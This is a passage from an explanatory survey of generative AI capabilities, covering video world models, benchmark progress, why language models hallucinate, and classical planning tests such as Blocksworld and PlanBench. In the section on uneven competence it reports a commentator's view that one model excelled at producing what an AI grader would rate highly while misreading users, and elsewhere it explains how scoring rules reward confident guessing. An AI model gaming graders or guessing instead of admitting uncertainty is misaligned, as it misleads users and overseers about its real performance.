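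GPT-Image-2.5 satisfied about twice as many lettering prompts after the rewrite. One task was to draw a sheet of paper with 12 rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". The same image model drew both sets of pictures, so it could already form the letters, and a large part of its trouble had been composing the text.

Adding words alone doesn't produce the gain. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for improving image prompts, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting, the score for space and perspective fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, while the partial-credit score stayed about the same. A prompt can specify three-point perspective, but the image model still has to draw the lines so that they meet correctly.

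Code solves the counting problem because a loop that runs 23 times draws exactly 23 dice. But GPT-4.1 rated the appearance of Astra's pictures lower than that of GPT-Image-2.5's, at 4.61 out of 10 compared with 5.51. Even with internet access, Astra failed most of the tasks on quantity and physical consistency.

A language model can also help after an image is drawn. In *RAISE* (2026), a vision-language model checks pictures against the requirements in the prompt, and the program keeps refining them. This raised the score on the original GenEval to 94% without further training. The design resembles Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo, but here an image model generates the candidates and another program checks them.

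### Whether video models learn laws of motion

Unlike an image model, a video model has to predict what happens next. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models learn the laws that govern the motion in their training videos. They trained diffusion models on simulated videos of coloured balls that rolled at a constant speed, collided or fell in a curve. Each model then received the first three frames of a new video, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. A program measured how far the speeds in the generated video were from the correct ones.

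For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest model in this comparison, trained on three million videos, had an error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This is nearly perfect, since the measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos. Outside that range, the model's error was 0.427. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million.

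Kang and colleagues then examined what the models did instead of applying a law. They trained one on only slow and fast balls and gave it a ball of medium speed. After the opening frames, the ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled one from the training videos. When the gap between the slow and fast training speeds was smaller, the model predicted most of the speeds in the gap correctly. In collisions, it did well on combinations of speeds surrounded by training examples and badly on those further out.

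They call this "case-based" behaviour because the model imitates the most similar example it has seen. In another experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When a test video began with a blue ball, the ball turned into a square. This kind of change happened in all 1,400 tests, which shows that the model matched examples by colour before shape. In further comparisons, size and speed ranked between colour and shape.

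The models were better at recombining familiar things. Kang and colleagues used eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, and put four in each scene, which gives 70 possible combinations. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of these and tested them on ten others. People judged 67% of the videos physically implausible after training on six combinations, but only 10% after training on 60. The amount of training video also increased tenfold, so the greater variety may not explain all of the improvement.

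The models in this experiment were small and trained on cartoon-like scenes. A commercial video model learns from far more varied footage, so fewer everyday scenes fall outside its training range. It may therefore appear to have learned physics even if it works the same way as the small models. The experiment doesn't establish whether large models work this way, but it does show that near-perfect prediction of familiar cases is poor evidence that a model has learned a law.

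### Tests against real footage

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a test that uses filmed experiments instead of simulated ones. Its 66 experiments involve solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a line of dominoes falls until it reaches a rubber duck. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 videos. A model receives the opening of a video, either a single frame or up to three seconds of footage, and generates the next five seconds.

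The score combines four measures of how closely the generated video matches the real one: where things move, when they move, how much they move and how the pixels look. The measure of where they move is

overlap = |R ∩ G| / |R ∪ G|

Here R is the set of pixels where something moved in the real video, and G is the same set for the generated video. If each video has movement in 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. If the dominoes beyond the duck fall in the generated video, the model's score drops because G then contains movement that R doesn't. Two real recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, so Motamed and colleagues set the score for a second real recording at 100%.

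The best of the eight systems tested scored 29.5%. How realistic a video looked was unrelated to how well it matched the physics. The systems included early versions of Sora and Runway, so the score is now mainly of historical interest, but the result supports the finding from the simulated balls that a model can make convincing videos without predicting the physics correctly.

A model could also score low because the test question was flawed. Rädsch and colleagues, including two of the original test's creators, found that over a third of its prompts were unclear or wrong. Some videos also contained movement unrelated to the experiment, which no model could have predicted. After they corrected the prompts, videos and scoring, they ranked six newer models, including Sora 2 and Grok Imagine Video, on both versions of the test. The reported correlation between the two rankings was 0.46, which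 means that roughly a quarter of the pairs of models swapped order. Small differences on the original test are therefore weak evidence about which model predicts physics better.

A video model may also show the correct physical outcome only because the prompt described it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall only because the prompt said it would. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models have learned regularities, such as that objects generally fall and liquids flow, but that nothing forces their videos to obey physical laws.

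### Solving mazes with video

A video can also show a solution to a problem. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that Google's Veo 3 could do many visual tasks without being trained for them specifically. They compared a video's frames to the written steps of a language model's reasoning and called the process "chain-of-frames". Each frame changes the scene a little, so a model might work through a spatial problem as it generates the video.

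In one test, Veo 3 received a picture of a maze and had to animate a marker moving from the start to the goal without crossing a wall. It solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. The improvement is large, but as with a language model's repeated attempts, it is useful only if something can identify the successful one.

A video model can also appear to solve a maze by altering it. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) therefore measures separately whether the maze stays unchanged and whether the moves follow the rules. On ordinary mazes, Sora 2 scored 96.5 for preserving the maze, while Veo 3.1 Fast scored 43.2. Sora 2 also followed the rules much better.

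A video that correctly solves a maze is a plan, since someone could follow the route it shows. This is evidence that video generators can do something resembling planning. But the maze is fully visible and doesn't change, and the model receives no feedback while the marker moves, just as a language model receives none while writing an itinerary.

### Worlds that respond to actions

Interactive world models accept input while they generate. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a text prompt and lets a user move through it in real time. If the user turns left, the model generates what is on the left. At release, Genie 3 could keep a scene consistent for a few minutes.

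An ordinary video model predicts the remaining frames from a prompt and perhaps an opening image. An interactive one predicts

p(next frame | frames so far, action)

and runs again after each action. As Kang and colleagues explain, the action might be a driver's steering or a control signal for a robot. To train such a model, developers need to know which action led to which change, and most videos don't include this information. The first Genie got around the problem by inferring the actions from videos of games.

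Learning from actions may also help a model understand cause and effect. Motamed and colleagues describe the objection that a model limited to watching can't intervene and see what changes, so it has difficulty separating causes from coincidences. For example, it may see thousands of people open umbrellas in the rain without learning whether opening an umbrella makes it rain. A child can find out by opening one on a dry day. *World Models* treats as an open question whether passive video is enough or a model needs to interact with its surroundings.

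Even a perfect simulator of this kind wouldn't be a planning agent, although Richens's theorem implies that a broadly competent agent must contain a world model. In the earlier notation for agents, the simulator supplies the environment's response, p(s′ | s, a), but not the policy, π(a | s), which chooses the action. If a user steers a simulated car towards a wall, the model generates a crash, and if the user steers along the road, it generates the road. Its training objective doesn't favour either outcome. When DeepMind placed its game-playing agent SIMA in worlds made by Genie 3, SIMA had a goal and chose the actions, while Genie 3 generated the results without receiving the goal.

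A developer can build a planner from a world model by adding a goal and a search, as in LeCun's design. The search takes a lot of computation if every candidate plan needs its own video, because four possible actions at each of ten steps already give more than a million sequences to compare.

The search can also make a model's errors more harmful. Suppose the model has never seen one odd movement and wrongly generates a simulated robot on the other side of a wall only when the robot makes that movement. A person exploring the simulation might never try it, but a program that compares thousands of sequences is likely to find and choose it because it looks like the shortest route. Kang and colleagues found the largest errors outside the range of the training data, and searching for unusually good results can lead a planner there.

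## What text generators can and cannot do in a single answer

A system that only answers questions avoids much of what makes planning hard, such as remembering last week's bookings or recovering from a cancelled flight. Researchers have repeatedly written question sets meant to stay hard for language models, and models have answered most of the questions in several of them within a year or two. The same models still invent facts and misread simple pictures.

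A model can also do a great deal of work before giving a single answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 may first write thousands of tokens of reasoning, and some tests let a model search the web or run code.

### Tests that stopped being hard

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, and the hardest group, Tier 4, is meant to be as difficult as research. When Epoch AI announced Tier 4 in July 2025, the top score was 6.25%, according to the prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* on Manifold. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In May 2026, forecasters on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year.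 In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

Most of this gain came from problems that no earlier model had solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, all models together had solved only eight of the 48 problems before GPT-5 Pro's attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and estimated that even unlimited attempts by all the models of that period would solve less than 70% of it.

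OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no sign of this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This comparison doesn't cover Astra.

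The scores also depend on what the model is allowed to do before answering. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 Pro web search and a tool for running code, and considers this fair because the problems aren't public and mathematicians look up papers too. The grading program checks only the final answer, so a model can get full marks without a proof.

Chollet's 2019 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, test a system on small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids before and after a change, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow. The system has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles in 2024. That December a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used about 170 times as much computation. In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. The leading models at first scored in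 the low single digits, but by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%.

### Where experts still lead

*Humanity's Last Exam* has lasted longer as a benchmark. According to Scale Labs, its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 experts in dozens of subjects, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. A question was eligible only if several leading models failed it, so early scores were bound to be low. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter and went to human reviewers. The organisers later removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web.

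When Humanity's Last Exam launched, OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The test's creators thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, and the record was 48.4% in February 2026. Progress then slowed. In August, Claude Fable 5 had the top score of 55.5% on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which leaves out questions with pictures. In late November, Scale Labs still listed a top score of 54.8% on the full set. Human experts score about 90% in their own fields.

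Errors in the exam itself may account for part of the remaining gap. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Where an official answer is wrong, a model would lose marks for answering correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) has switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

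HLE-Diamond comes closer to testing a single answer, because models get one attempt and no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. But they can still reason at length before answering. Across Artificial Analysis' whole index, which includes agent tasks as well as questions, Opus 5.5 scored 23 points more at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest, and its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Someone who tries the lowest setting may therefore think the model is much less capable than its published scores suggest.

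### Why models invent facts

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

During pretraining, a model can learn to spell words it has seldom seen, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such patterns, so a model can learn a person's birthday only if its training text contains it.

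Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are about people whose birthday is stated only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. The next birthday question from the same source is similar to the removed statement, so the chance that the model has never seen the answer is also about 20%. This method of using items that appear once to estimate how many are unseen goes back to Alan Turing.

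A model that has only been pretrained will usually guess when asked for a birthday it doesn't know, because it has learned to say "I don't know" only as often as people do in its training text. Its guess has about one chance in 365 of being right. It should therefore get about 20% of birthday questions wrong even if every statement in the training text is true.

Kalai and colleagues prove a more careful version. In their model of arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

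error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements whose fact appears once, N is the number of statements, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. With δ at zero, the floor in the example is about 18%. With only 1,000 statements, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem gives no useful floor.

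Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier result of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of their floor disappears once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it. Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption about probabilities to avoid this.

The floor on the error rate depends on calibration, which pretraining encourages. If a model gave too much total probability to the answers it rated most likely, training could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities down. A finished chatbot doesn't have to stay calibrated in this sense, so it can avoid the floor by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, pointing out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers would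 never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

### Why models guess instead of declining

Developers could train models to decline to answer more often, but most tests give them a reason not to. Suppose two models take a 100-question exam. Both can answer 60 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40. One answers "I don't know" to those 40. The other guesses and gets about ten right and 30 wrong, so it scores higher if the exam counts only right answers.

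| Points lost for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Bold model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model that guesses more scores ten points higher, although 30% of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam was one of the nine.

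They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can also encourage guessing. If correct answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. A guess will occasionally earn a reward, and training will then make that guess more likely. There is some evidence that later training affects calibration. In tests OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

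This argument explains why a developer might tolerate guessing, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the tests have caused, or that better grading would be enough. To decline at the right moments, a model also needs some way to detect when its answer is likely to be wrong.

### How often models hallucinate now

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models, without tools, on 3,000 factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and declining scores 0, so the net score runs from −100 to 100. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

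In April 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 20, according to Artificial Analysis, so it answered about 37% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was 86%, which is the share of the remaining 43% of questions that it answered incorrectly instead of declining, not the share of all its answers that were false.

The published scores for two newer models give the following approximate results:

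| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

These scores come from a revised test without the easiest questions, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon declines far more often when it doesn't have the right answer. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable does better if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm is nine times the benefit, as it might be in medicine, Fable's score falls to about −130 and Carbon's stays slightly above zero.

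The large difference between these models supports the view that developers have considerable control over how often a finished model guesses. But a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on the test in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Questions that call for a list seem particularly difficult. *ListQA* (2026) asked about subjects such as films, food and places of interest, and people checked the answers to about 200 questions. On average, 35% of the items listed by GPT-5.4 and 39% of those listed by Claude Opus 4.7 were correct. Lists make guessing easy because a model can add another plausible item, and the reader may not know how many there should be.

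### Producing and judging

People who can write a good answer can usually recognise one. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues tested whether this is also true of generative models. They compared how well models and people produced text and images, then tested how well each understood such outputs by having them choose the right one from several options or answer questions about one. The models often produced better work than people but did worse on the tests of understanding, though the gap varied between tasks. They concluded that a model that produces good output doesn't necessarily have the understanding that such output would suggest in a person.

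*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4 judged whether 100 plans were valid. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Its verdicts were right 61% of the time, while accepting every plan would have been right 55% of the time.

This seems to conflict with another result by Kalai and colleagues, that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Their proof uses the generator as a classifier that labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the classifier mislabels a fraction q of an even mix of true and false statements, the generator's error rate must be at least about 2q. A model that seldom writes falsehoods must therefore have probabilities that separate true statements from false ones fairly well.

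The two findings can both be true because they come from different tests of judgement. Kalai and colleagues read the verdict from the model's probabilities, while West and colleagues asked the model questions. A model's probabilities may contain useful information even if the model gives a poor verdict when asked. The false statements in the proof are also random errors, which are easier to spot than one impossible step in a nearly correct plan.

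West's experiments used models from 2023, which didn't reason at length before giving a verdict. Humanity's Last Exam provides some newer evidence, because each model must state how confident it is in its own answer. Scale Labs summarises the typical gap between confidence and accuracy as a calibration error. When the exam launched, models had errors above 80 percentage points and accuracy below 10%. In November 2026, the most accurate model had an error of 39 points, and the second most accurate had an error of 20. Models have become much better at judging their own answers, but the most accurate one is still badly overconfident. West's experiments also tested whether models could answer questions about their own work, which the exam doesn't test.

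A language model may grade answers well when it has the correct ones to compare them with, but poorly when it has to find the mistakes itself. In *ListQA*, a language model graded the lists, and its scores had a correlation of 0.965 with those based on human grading.

### Why competence is uneven

Being able to solve research-level mathematics hasn't always meant that a language model could count the letters in a short word, as it would for a person. This is partly because of what the model's training text covers. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times. Obscure facts may appear once or never, and popular misconceptions may appear more often than the truth. Reinforcement learning is poor at making up for missing facts, because rewarding a model for getting one person's birthday right teaches it nothing about anyone else's.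 Practice at algebra, by contrast, can help with new equations.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also improves some abilities more than others, because it's harder to write a program that checks whether an answer was what the user wanted than one that marks an equation. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what users wanted, and that it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one writer's assessment, but it fits the explanation, as does the rapid progress on FrontierMath, whose problems were written to have answers that a program can check. A better test would compare gains on the reasoning and knowledge halves of HLE-Diamond. If training with verifiable rewards is the main cause, the reasoning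 half should improve faster.

Language models can miscount the letters in a word because they receive text as tokens, which often contain several letters. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten attempts DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and other models gave answers as high as 7. A model may receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it has to identify the letters in each token before it can count them. DeepSeek-R1 counts reliably because, instead of answering immediately, it first spells out the word, which makes each letter a separate piece of text that it can process.

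More reasoning doesn't fix every simple mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks were chosen because people find them easy and at least one of a group of leading models had failed them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get every repeat and every close variant of a task right.

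Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped far less with these tasks than with text and symbols. One likely reason is that a model can spell out a word it already knows but can't recover a detail it failed to take in from the picture. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models had improved significantly on the test over the previous six months, so these failures may not last long.

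## Can language models plan?

Each step in a plan has to be possible in the situation that the earlier steps leave behind. Researchers test the ability to plan with classical planning problems, in which a system receives a starting state, a goal and a list of allowed actions. It has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Nothing unexpected happens along the way, so the system can write the whole plan in advance. A program can then check every step and reject a plan that sounds sensible but doesn't work.

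### The same problem under strange names

In Blocksworld, the setting of Kambhampati's renaming test, a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. In the problem below, a blue block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on top. A block is "clear" if nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it. The right-hand column shows the same problem with every name replaced by a random string.

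| | Ordinary version | Disguised version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Blue is on orange. Orange is on the table. Blue is clear. The hand is empty. | tov x4 k9. dwex k9. pilk x4. sarn. |
| Goal | Orange is on blue. | tov k9 x4. |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange. | vopt x4 k9. |
| Step 2 | Put down blue. | grel x4. |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange. | zund k9. |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue. | mief k9 x4. |

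The prompt also includes the rules for each action. The hand can unstack blue from orange only if blue is on orange, blue is clear, and the hand is empty. Afterwards those three facts are false, the hand is holding blue, and orange is clear. In the disguised version, the same action, "vopt x4 k9", requires tov x4 k9, pilk x4 and sarn. It makes all three false and makes rubo x4 and pilk k9 true.

Anyone who has unpacked a box knows that the thing on top has to come off first, so they can solve the ordinary version from experience. Nobody has experience of "vopt", so the only way to solve the disguised version is to work through the rules. A conventional planning program treats the two columns as the same problem. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on the subject matter.

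If a language model did equally well on both versions, that would therefore be evidence against Kambhampati's retrieval view. Failure on the disguised version is harder to interpret, because the model may have been relying on familiar plans, or it may be able to reason from rules but lose track of the strings, as many people would.

### GPT-4 and o1

Kambhampati's group created *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests, and has kept running new models on 600 of its Blocksworld problems. Each has three to five blocks and needs at most 16 steps. In the version with misleading names, "pick up" becomes "attack" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". These are the numbers of problems that two models solved without seeing a worked example:

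| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) report the GPT-4 results in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They also gave 50 people one ordinary problem each, and 39 produced a valid plan. Further training on 1,000 solved problems did little for GPT-3, which then solved only 122 of the 600.

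GPT-4's mistakes went beyond trying to lift a block before clearing it. Valmeekam and colleagues checked its plans again under much looser rules, where the hand could carry out any action at any time and no action made an existing fact false. About 39% of the plans still didn't reach the goal.

Even so, the plans were useful as rough drafts. A conventional program that repairs faulty plans averaged 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 starting from nothing. This advantage disappeared when the problem used misleading names, and the program needed 16.1 steps starting from GPT-4's plan. GPT-4 seems to have contributed general knowledge about how people move blocks, which didn't help when the problem was no longer described in terms of blocks.

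In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, within a week of the preview's release. It succeeded with ordinary names and, more surprisingly, with random strings, where earlier models had scored almost nothing. GPT-4 had solved only 10% of the problems with misleading names, even when the group told it how to translate them back into ordinary ones. Kambhampati had described language models as approximate retrieval systems, but he and his co-authors called o1 an "approximate reasoner".

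The success rate of o1-preview fell to 23.6% on 110 larger problems, which had six to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, even with ordinary names. When the researchers changed the goals of 100 problems to make them impossible, the model recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but useless plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

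### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported a similar collapse on larger problems. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle that they could make larger one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

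The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Many commentators took these results as proof that reasoning models don't really reason.

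Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listing Claude Opus as his co-author. He argued that the models were running out of space or stopping short of printing thousands of moves. A 15-disc puzzle takes 32,767 moves, and each move takes several tokens, so the full list wouldn't fit in the 64,000 tokens available. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models could write one. He also noted that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who can be together, and six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The Apple group had counted the unsolvable puzzles as failures by the models.

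Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke. It doesn't account for all of the results. He was right about the impossible puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lack of space explains the failures at 15 discs but not those at around ten, because the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs would have fit. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so being able to do it shows little about planning.

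The original experiment's Tower of Hanoi results show little about planning, for much the same reason. The method for solving the puzzle is well known, so it mainly tests whether a model can carry out a long routine without making a mistake, which the models of early 2025 often couldn't do.

### Language models against planning programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since added Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models couldn't have seen the tasks in training. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans had over 1,000 steps.

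Each language model received the rules and the task in a formal planning language, along with two solved examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The validation program VAL checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three conventional planners, allowing each 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. LAMA solved 204 tasks, DecStar 227 and Scorpion Maidu 234. They then retested the language models after replacing all the names with random strings.

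| Problem | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld: stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: serving sandwiches to children with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: painting a pattern with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
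| Rovers: collecting samples and images on a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban: pushing boxes in a warehouse | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

This ability is recent. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with disguised names. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both came out in 2025, and Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains most of the difference between them. Some of the valid plans were very long, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729 steps for the lift problem. These plans are hard to reconcile with the conclusion many readers drew from the Apple study, that reasoning models can't produce long, correct sequences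 of moves.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the kinds of problem in the test. Gemini solved 36 more tasks in Childsnack and Spanner combined, but Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks across the other six kinds, compared with Gemini's 156. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do particularly well when the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, for example, an agent that gathers enough spanners before it reaches the nuts will succeed however large the task is.

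Sokoban has no such routine. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner stays there and can make the puzzle impossible. A good solver has to foresee this several moves ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only a third of the Sokoban tasks. It did about as badly in Rovers, where the conventional planner solved nearly twice as many tasks as Gemini.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer tasks when names were disguised, which counts against Kambhampati's retrieval argument. But GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer, falling from 157 tasks to 93, so some models in use in 2025 still relied heavily on names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a similar loss in the older Qwen 2.5-72B, which solved 27 of 40 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 16 of the same 40 with meaningless ones.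 The model never declined to answer, but with meaningless names it wrote more actions that were badly formed or impossible at that point in the plan.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that, despite the random strings, it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules. It might work out, for example, that a problem about pushing things around a grid must be Sokoban, and then use what it had learned about Sokoban in training. It never identified the other four kinds of problem. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, though, because it solved seven fewer disguised tasks in each group of four.

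These results are strong evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't just retrieving finished plans, but it may still have been using familiar procedures. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always produces a working plan, without any search and with very little looking ahead. The plan may be much longer than necessary, though, because the method takes apart stacks that were already correct.

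Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Finding a shortest plan is much harder, and they say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage there. A language model does not guarantee that its plan is the shortest, or even that it works, so they needed VAL to check that the plans were valid.

The conventional planners also used far less computing power. They ran on one processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gibibytes of graphics-processor memory. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues object that a language model also has to start again with every new task. They propose having the model write a planner instead of a plan. For example, it could write one function that lists the states reachable from the current one and another that recognises the goal. Developers could test this code once,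 and an ordinary search program could then use it on thousands of tasks without calling the model again.

This suits a delivery company that solves the same kind of problem every morning. It is less suitable for a one-off problem stated in plain English, because describing the task formally may be most of the work. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that current models have trouble choosing which features of a situation to include in the description.

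### Why other tests give lower scores

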